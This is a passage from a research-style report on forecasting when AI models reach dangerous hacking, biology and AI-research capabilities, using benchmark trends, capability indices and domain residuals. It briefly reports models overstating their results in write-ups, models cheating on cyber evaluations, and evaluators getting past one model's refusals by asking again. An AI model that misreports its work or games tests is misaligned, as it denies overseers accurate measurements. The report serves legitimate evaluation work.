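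The percentages are also hard to extrapolate. On text troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts, or about 83% correct. A perfect score would be only 127% above the experts, so the trend has to flatten soon even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Nobody has published a biology scale like the cyber time horizon that could continue past a perfect score. A forecaster can estimate when models will reach the top of these tests, but needs separate evidence, such as human trials, to estimate when they will help a novice enough to be dangerous.

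### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is a dangerous capability mainly because it could speed up the development of all the others. Early tests used software tasks as a stand-in for AI research. The AI Security Institute found that the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

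These figures come from real tasks, so they are more relevant than a benchmark score but harder to compare over time, because the mix of tasks can change. If staff gave the agents only those two types of work, in equal amounts, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 80% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Staff might also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the rate would understate progress.

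Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested something closer to invention. It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and measured how much of the human method's gain they achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't extend the series. Epoch AI would need a new human discovery for each generation of models, and these discoveries would vary in difficulty.

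OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test could support very different dates for "automated AI research", so a forecaster has to decide whether the term means completing assigned tasks or coming up with new methods.

### Extending a short series

A forecaster can extend a field's own trend in much the same way as the trend in an index, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting models' time horizons. The forecast is the date when the line reaches the chosen threshold.

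An invented example shows how sensitive that date can be to measurement error. Suppose evaluators test three models, five months apart, and measure horizons of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The horizon doubles every five months. A threshold of 16 hours is four doublings above the latest model, so the line reaches it in 20 months. Now suppose the first two measurements stay the same but the third is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

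| Latest model's measured horizon | Fitted doubling time | Time until the line reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 7.1 months | 32 months |
| 60 minutes | 5.0 months | 20 months |
| 90 minutes | 3.9 months | 14 months |

One uncertain measurement moves the date by 18 months. If the series had seven models with the same spacing and doubling time, the same errors in the last measurement would give dates between 18 and 23 months away. Adding models reduces the effect of one bad measurement, but it can't fix an error that affects every measurement, such as human times that are consistently too short. It also doesn't help much if the pace of progress changes.

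The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. OpenAI's two figures for research tasks, 23% in March and 46% in October, are too few to show whether progress follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve, since both fit equally well. The line reaches 99% in early 2028, while the S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top, reaches it in mid-2029.

### Asking experts for a date

Forecasters can also ask experts when a model will cross a threshold. They describe the event, ask each expert how likely it is to happen by certain dates (or by what date it is as likely as not), and combine the answers, often by taking the median. This works even where no usable data series exists, as with the ability to invent training methods. Experts can also consider what a fitted line leaves out, such as a larger training run about to finish.

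The wording of the event can matter as much as the experts' knowledge. Suppose a panel had forecast when an AI model would "break into a hardened company network without help". Its members could disagree over whether Zero Energy counted. The models had no human help and no planted route, but the setup error gave them extra access and nobody was defending the network. A usable question has to specify the starting access, defences, token budget and required success rate, much the same details that make test results comparable.

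Expert forecasts can also err in the same direction as a trend line. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts mostly underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Constantin reported that even the people who built the Zero Energy range had expected it "to hold for a lot longer", according to Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive.

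### Token budgets and tools

Both methods need a measurement of what current models can do, and the result depends on how much computing power evaluators let the models use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that on hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, that sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

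A small token budget limits models most on long tasks. Across the institute's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens and a week to billions. This is only an average, and Mythos Preview solved the institute's longest tasks within the smaller budget. But no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a forecaster who had seen only runs with smaller budgets would have thought that no model could complete it.

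A fixed token budget can also distort the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, which tend to get stuck. For models released over the past year, the institute found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a doubling time of five months on the smaller budget would be about three months on the larger one.

The AI Security Institute kept the small budget of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend because it made old and new models comparable, and because with larger budgets success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. That is reasonable for maintaining the trend, but an attacker could afford more. The institute reports that a run with 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2.

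The AI Security Institute now tests leading models with several compute budgets and wants evaluators to publish the whole curve of performance against computing power. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. If that works, evaluators could test more models and extend data series that now contain too few. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Biology questions may be more like HealthBench than like hacking tasks in this respect, but the institute hasn't published a comparable study of its biology tests.

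A model's score also depends on the instructions and software around it. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving these for one model, the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic setup to reach a 25% success rate. Anyone who compares last year's model in a basic setup with this year's in a better one will therefore overestimate how much the model itself has improved.

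### Replacing saturated tests

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by building a harder test, but months of work on Zero Energy gave the institute very little extra time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has tried to build a test that stays useful for longer. Its *FrontierCyber* test uses real phones, databases and other products, with no planted weaknesses. This also makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published solution, which it can sometimes do on tests based on known flaws.

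Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, so the test can measure further progress.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels don't predict model performance very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Nobody knows in advance how difficult a challenge is when no weakness has been planted in it. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong, so it revises its estimates after seeing how models perform and judges ability across the whole set. It also records partial progress, such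 as finding a real flaw without building a complete attack from it.

Using real products also makes trends harder to measure. Companies fix flaws, and published flaws become easier to exploit, so the same challenge can become harder or easier between June and September. Irregular therefore compares models only when it tests them on the same version at the same time. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is sound, but a forecaster can't just add next year's score to it. Irregular would have to retest some older models on each new version to make the scores comparable.

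Cheating can distort results on any of these tests, because a model that finds a flaw in a test can score well without the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). The institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long run and decide which parts to investigate.

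### Results that outsiders can't check

The details of direct tests of dangerous capabilities are often secret. The AI Security Institute doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks, and it gives the three image-based biology tasks no descriptive names. Irregular leaves out technical details of flaws that may still exist in products people use. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of models' training data, which helps a test stay valid longer. But without these details, outside forecasters can't judge whether a rise in scores came from a few unusual tasks, or whether the tasks resemble the threat they care about.

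The institute partly addresses this by publishing scores relative to human experts, along with its methods and some of its testing software. Outsiders can then see the direction of progress and run similar tests, but they can't fill gaps in the record. The institute's public biology series covers models released up to October 2025, so a forecaster extending it to the end of 2026 has to start from results more than a year old.

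## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general capability?

If dangerous capabilities rose in step with general capability, a general index could fill the gaps in the record. At first sight they do, because AI models have improved at nearly everything in recent years. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models that took both. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage of the analysis gives the last two figures the other way round, but the gap is small either way.)

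These high correlations prove little, because the models come from different years. Suppose developers release three models a year for three years, and each year's models beat all earlier ones in both chemistry and hacking. Within each year, though, ranking the models by hacking score reverses their ranking by chemistry score. The rank correlation within any year is then −1, the lowest possible value. Across all nine models it is 0.8, higher than Epoch AI's median.

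Epoch AI warns that tests can agree more closely when they cover models released years apart. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

### Holding general ability fixed

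Comparing models released at about the same time, or models with similar index scores, is more informative. A model's domain residual is how far its ability in one field lies above or below what its general index score predicts. In Epoch AI's domain indices, a domain score equal to the general score means the model performs as expected, so the residual is the domain score minus the general score.

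When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 166 on the general ECI (169 after later revisions), 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. Its residuals were therefore +4 in mathematics and −2 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in general and 167 in software, a residual of +3, so GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead overall but 3 points behind in software. The ECI rises by about 14 points a year, so the 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress.

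Readers of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, would not have expected this. The announcement described the model as state of the art in software engineering and reported a 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Domain residuals also have limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the general scale, and their scores on each domain index are fixed at the same values. Their residuals are zero by definition, even if one of them was unusually good in a domain. Because every domain index rises at the same overall pace, residuals also can't reveal a domain where all developers' models are improving unusually fast.

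### Evidence for one main dimension

The main evidence that abilities move together comes from principal component analysis, the method of weighting test scores described earlier. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, Greg Burnham applied it to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. The main tests in it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science test, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do better on all of them.

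Burnham then compared the components with those found in random data of the same shape. The first was much larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component, "Claudiness", gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use and negative weights to tests of video understanding and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

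This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis pools models from different dates, so general progress over time contributes to the first component, as it did to the correlation of 0.8 in the invented example. Burnham estimated each missing score from the scores of five similar models, which probably makes the tests look more alike than they are. The data also contain almost no hacking tests, so a common factor in mathematics, programming and reasoning is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

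Burnham offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The two worlds differ more for dangerous capabilities. In the deep world, a model would get better at designing a pathogen even if nobody had trained it for anything similar. In the contingent world, that would happen only if developers worked on something closely related, such as ordinary biology research. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

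Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Epoch AI has since tested models on at least one unusual subject, IKEA furniture assembly, using questions about photos of half-built furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. That fits the deep world, but it again shows only progress over time, so it can't rule out the contingent world.

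The common factor may also change as developers change how they train models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies principal component analysis to the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with time as a third dimension. This design can track whether the factor grows stronger or weaker, which an analysis of pooled scores can't. Krakauer also notes that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. By that definition, the evidence for a general factor would be that models which are better at writing code are usually also better at translating and planning experiments, not that one model can do all three.

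An older study, *Safetywashing* (2024), looked at hazardous knowledge itself. It combined models' results on capability benchmarks into one score and compared that score with their results on tests meant to measure safety. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with general capability, including tests of truthfulness, but tests of bias correlated much less. For weaponization risk, the correlation was significant and negative. Since the tests measured safety, this presumably means that more capable models were less safe because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

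Hazardous knowledge seemed to rise with general capability in 2024. A link is least surprising here, because a test of hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary science exam. The study also found that safety results were strongly associated with training compute, so its correlations partly reflect differences in the size of training runs. They don't establish that two models with the same general score would know the same amount about pathogens.

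### Hacking ability in spring 2026

Hacking allows a better test because Epoch AI has an index for it, the Cyber ECI. The general index includes few hacking tests, so Epoch AI first recalculates it with 34 cyber benchmarks added, which puts hacking and general tests on a common scale. It then holds each test's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. To get a range for each model, it repeats the calculation 2,000 times with slightly different estimates and random selections of the model's results.

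The tests vary widely. In one of the easiest, a model has to turn plain English into computer commands, while on CyScenarioBench it gets credit only for complete attacks. Most tests allow one attempt, but on OpenAI's 15 simulated networks a model gets 16 attempts at each and needs to succeed only once. The formula can allow for the extra attempts by treating those networks as easier. Only one benchmark in the June 2026 version, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses on defence.

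Epoch AI also had to decide what counts as a perfect score on ExploitGym. The benchmark tests whether models can use 898 real software flaws to run their own code on the target, but its creators estimate that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of at least 50% would give similar results.

This index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the hacking trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, the similar ExploitBench, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and a test of stealing from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), where it exploited every contract it was given. The lead didn't show up on older tests because both models scored close to the maximum. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos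 Preview, which really was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

A model can be ahead of the hacking trend because it is ahead in everything, in which case its hacking ability is no higher than its general capability predicts. GPT-5.5's general score helps check whether this is true of GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI put that score at 158.7, while the trend line was at 160.1 on the model's release date. This places GPT-5.5 about five weeks behind the general trend, but three months ahead of the hacking trend. The 90% range for its general score is 156.4 to 161.5, so it may have been on the general trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, was about six weeks ahead of the general trend.

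Mythos Preview has no general ECI score, so its residual can only be bounded. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 on the same day as Mythos 5, scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in general when selected companies received it in April, it was about 3 points, or two and a half months, ahead of the general trend. That is much less than its estimated seven-month lead in hacking, which suggests that it was unusually good at hacking for its general ability. But the range for its hacking lead begins at three months, so the residual might also have been small.

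| Model | Position relative to general trend | Position relative to hacking trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 5 weeks behind | About 3 months ahead |
| Mythos Preview | 2.5 months ahead, if it matched Claude Fable 5 | About 7 months ahead |

General ability still mattered a great deal. Meta released Muse Spark one day after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview. Muse Spark completed none of the attacks on CyScenarioBench, while Mythos Preview completed 29.2%. Muse Spark's general score was 152.6, about 7 points below the trend at the time. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May with a general score of 157.7, completed 16.6%. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 therefore rank in the same order on the general index as on CyScenarioBench, though the index can't be used to predict the size of Mythos Preview's lead.

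Different hacking skills may also have separate residuals. Mythos Preview has a large lead in exploiting known flaws, but its lead in finding flaws is less clear. In April and May 2026, as companies used it to check their own software, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

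### Different fields, different speeds

Residuals on the ECI amount to a few months, partly because the domain indices share a scale with the general one. Time horizons in different fields have no such built-in link, and they differ much more. In 2025, METR estimated time horizons in other fields by applying its formula to published scores on nine benchmarks.

| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
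|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Models' time horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming, but they were growing at a similar rate. Closing that gap takes between five and seven doublings, or about two years at four months each, which matches METR's own estimate of the delay. A forecaster could get a reasonable date for computer use by adding two years to the date implied by the programming trend.

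No fixed delay would work for self-driving. If two fields started with equal horizons, and one horizon doubled every 4 months and the other every 20, after three years the first would be 512 times as long as at the start and the second 3.5 times. Their correlation over time would still be high because both would have risen every year.

On video questions, METR could not calculate a useful time horizon because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Human working time is therefore a useful common unit for comparing fields only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

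METR considers each result noisy, because many of the human times are estimates and for some benchmarks it had only one overall score per model. The comparison included no tests of dangerous capabilities, although METR listed a hacking benchmark and a biology benchmark as possible next steps. Hands-on laboratory work may resemble driving more than mathematics, since it also involves the physical world, but these data aren't enough to tell. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current guide to the measure, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

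### How far behind are open-weight models?

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models seem to differ between hacking and general ability. The two lags should be about the same if hacking ability followed general ability closely.

| Measure | Published | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ECI | May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
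| AI Security Institute, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, The Last Ones | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Best models | About 7 months |
| Cyber ECI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Each row covers different models or dates, so the rows alone don't show that open-weight developers are weaker at hacking than at other things. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows a fairer comparison. It came out in June 2026 with a general ECI of 152.0. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 in November 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind in general ability. Its lag in hacking was four to seven months, which is no longer than its general lag and possibly shorter.

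The lag also changes quickly from one model to the next. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, whose weights it planned to release at the end of July. Its general score was 157.3, a level that closed models had first passed in March, between four and five months earlier. Comparing Kimi K3's lag in general ability with GLM-5.2's lag in hacking would show a difference between the two fields even if each model lagged equally in both.

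Even the general lag in May depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, which would be about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because a new record by a closed model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes. But an official planning safeguards would expect about seven months of lead time from the gap in points and only four from the reported lag.

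The October figure has a different complication, because it comes after the jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July the AI Security Institute cautioned that its own result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce those jumps. The longer lag on the Cyber ECI may mean open-weight developers were still catching up with those two models.

The institute's results also make it possible to compare models with similar general scores. For each open-weight model, the institute named the closed model that performed most similarly, and both models have scores on the general index.

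| Open-weight model | General ECI | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

Both models did as well on short tasks as closed models with slightly higher general scores, but on the long simulated attack they did only as well as closed models with lower general scores, or worse. Where the institute found a match, the general scores differ by about 3 points or less, and the uncertainty in each score is nearly as large. The general index would therefore have predicted these two models' hacking ability fairly well. If the differences are real, they suggest that open-weight models have more trouble sustaining a long attack than carrying out its individual steps. The institute says it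 can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on the network lacks a hacking skill or the ability to keep working towards a distant goal.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached a similar overall judgment. It found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released, but was still well behind the strongest closed American models. Models that are behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

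### Why models are uneven

Developers' training priorities are the clearest cause of residuals. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have scored higher in software than their general scores predict. A forecaster could use such a lasting residual, for example, to predict that the next Claude model will be a few points better at programming than its ECI implies. But priorities change. Earlier Claude models were clearly weaker in mathematics, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have mathematics scores within 1 point of their general scores.

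Residuals can also arise because developers can more easily train models on tasks that a computer can check. METR points out that nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to score, which probably makes benchmarks easier for AI than real work in the same field. In ExploitGym, a model reads a secret piece of text to prove that its attack worked, and a developer could use the same kind of check in training. Positive residuals therefore seem more likely in hacking than in laboratory biology.

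Getting better at a skill that is easy to check can also improve a related skill. Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms when searching software for security flaws. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

Poor tools can hold back a model that has the necessary skill. OSWorld, which introduced a test of computer use, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks played a part in 75% of the failures it examined. This kind of lag could disappear suddenly if someone built a better way for models to click, without any change in general ability. But tools can't explain the whole lag in computer use, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read the underlying text of a web page.

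Finally, developers can deliberately limit what a model knows about dangerous subjects. They might leave texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose that knowledge. If this worked, the model could score high on a general capability index and still know little about these pathogens, so a forecast based on the index would overestimate the danger.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is different, because the ability is still there. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a finished program operates. The institute got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Counting each refusal as a failure would have lowered the hacking score and produced a false residual.

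## How can a specific capability be predicted from an index, and can the two forecasts be combined?

When general capability and hacking ability are closely correlated, a forecaster can use a general capability index to predict when models will reach a given level of hacking ability. To make this derived forecast, the forecaster extends the index's trend and then converts the projected value into an expected score on the dangerous task. The conversion uses a curve fitted to models that have both an index value and a score on that task.

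Epoch AI publishes such a curve for each benchmark, with the real scores plotted behind it, so anyone can look up the score implied by a given ECI value. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, used the same kind of conversion to make predictions for the end of 2026. The top ECI value was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra forecast 169. That seemed to correspond to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Cotra lowered this to about 80%, expecting progress to slow near the maximum. But an S-shaped curve already flattens near the top, so a further reduction makes sense only if some of the problems are faulty or unusually hard. Cotra did not adjust the implied score for Tier 4, which was far from saturation.

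### From an index value to a date

Suppose the best model has an index value of 170, and the record rises by 15 points a year. Suppose also that the dangerous task has a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.1. The best model is 5 points below the task's difficulty, so its expected score is 38%.

Suppose also that a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model scores 80%. Running the formula backwards gives the index value at which that should happen:

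C = 175 + ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.1 = 175 + 13.9 = 188.9

The index has to rise by 18.9 points, which takes about 15 months.

If models are 9 points better in this field than their general scores predict (a domain residual of +9), the best model performs on this task as if its index value were 179. It then needs only 9.9 more points to reach 80%, which takes about 8 months, 7 months less than before.

Small changes in the other numbers also move the date.

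| Change to the example | Months until the score reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Index rises 12 or 18 points a year | 19 or 13 |
| Task difficulty is 180 or 170 | 19 or 11 |
| Slope is 0.08 or 0.12 | 18 or 13 |
| Field is 9 points ahead | 8 |

The definition of success matters even more. In the original example, the best model reaches a 50% success rate in 4 months, 80% in 15 and 95% in 28. If a threshold only requires a model to be "able to do the task", without specifying a success rate, the date on which it is crossed could vary by two years.

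The conversion is least reliable when every model so far has scored close to zero. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 4% instead of 2% implies that the model is 7 index points closer to the task's difficulty, or about 6 months of progress. On a test with 50 tasks, that difference in score is one extra success. Near the middle of the curve, the same two percentage points correspond to less than one index point. A forecaster who relied on the overestimated difficulty of a new benchmark would predict too late a date.

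### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

The two-step method developed from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute. Researchers normally derive a scaling law by training several models of different sizes with the same recipe. Few can afford this, and the result holds only for that recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) derives scaling laws from existing models instead.

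They assumed that all models draw on the same few underlying abilities, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. Two relations follow:

ability = a × log(training compute) + b, where a and b depend on the model family

expected task score = σ(weighted sum of abilities + constant)

The second relation has no term for the model family, so a forecaster can fit it to models from many developers at once, including closed models whose training compute is secret.

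Ruan and colleagues measured the abilities by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together explained about 97%, so the researchers described each model with three numbers. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

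They then fitted curves to the 47 models trained with the least compute and predicted the results of the other 30. Earlier researchers had thought that models learned some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, suddenly at a certain size. The curves rose smoothly and predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did.

The results on agents are more relevant to forecasting hacking. AgentBench and AgentBoard test whether a model can complete tasks that take many steps. Ruan and colleagues set aside the best tenth of models on each benchmark and predicted their results from those of weaker models. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on the models' scores on a programming test. But this evidence is limited, because the best tenth consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

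The team also published predictions in May 2024 for models that did not yet exist. By 1 September it had tested them on 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still fitted well. This is better evidence than a backtest because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the results. But the test covered only four months and ended just before the first reasoning models arrived.

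In their study of prompting techniques, curves fitted to 12 well-chosen models predicted about as well as curves fitted to all 47. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities on a small budget might therefore get a usable conversion curve from a dozen models that vary widely in ability, instead of only the newest ones.

### A forecast for the start of 2026

In early 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, used the two-step method to forecast agents' results on three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (500 real software problems), Cybench, and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research). *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* presented this work and also compared one-step and two-step methods.

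A one-step method predicts a benchmark score directly from training compute or a model's release date. A two-step method uses compute or date to predict a general measure of capability, then uses that measure to predict the score. The researchers tried two general measures. One was the first principal component of models' benchmark scores. The other was an Elo rating, as used in chess, calculated from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. This gives six methods, because compute and date can each predict the score directly or through either general measure.

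The researchers backtested all six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. For their forecasts, they chose the method that goes from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score, which had been competitive with the others. It is also practical because release dates and Elo ratings are public even for closed models. But the leaderboard used ordinary questions, so the backtest couldn't show how well the method works on long agent tasks.

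The researchers made two forecasts for each benchmark, a low-elicitation forecast for a general-purpose agent with a simple setup and a high-elicitation forecast for the best agents anyone would build. For the start of 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They warned that the method did not account for recent gains from giving models more computing power when they run, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative.

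The best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The high forecast therefore overshot by about 6 points, and the median in a survey of human forecasters, 88%, overshot by about as much. Scores had barely changed by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released with a score of 80.8%, but Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark. So a model passed 87% at most about three months after the forecast date.

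The low forecast of 54% was probably much too low, although the evidence is indirect. The closest match to its conditions is a February 2026 run of the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 came first. That run used the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for every model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that this makes the comparison fair but leaves out the benefit of a setup tailored to each model. The forecast could have been right only if the best models scored about 27 points lower without a tailored setup. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a model's setup for hacking tasks, the model's score rose by only about 10 points.

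Cybench and RE-Bench show how much such comparisons depend on test conditions. At the end of 2025, the top Cybench result was 82%, while the median forecast in the survey was 62%. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved that result by solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, out of 40 in the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89%, but on a subset of 35 tasks and averaged over 30 attempts at each. Someone checking a forecast could choose between these two results, which are 7 points apart. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the subset, so within weeks Cybench went from a good test of the forecast to a saturated one.

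On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching a strong human solution, so models can score above 1. The best result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, close to the survey median of 1.1. But it covered only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The highest possible average is about 1.82 on all seven tasks, but on five it could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. An S-shaped curve needs a maximum, so leaving out tasks changes the curve as well as the score.

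### How much does the index explain?

Even if a forecaster knew next year's index value exactly, converting it into a forecast of a specific capability would still add error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates this error for time horizons. The researchers fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models that METR had tested. On the rest, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Of the 38 benchmarks in the index, 18 had enough data for the same test, and the median benchmark explained 62%. Predictions from SWE-Bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average. An index can therefore predict a capability better than a single test that seems more closely related to it.

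In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tested whether using more than one number per model would help predict benchmark scores. The data were scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, with each effort setting counted as a separate configuration. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The results for the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tool use were as follows.

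| What the prediction used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors extracted from the other benchmarks | 81% |

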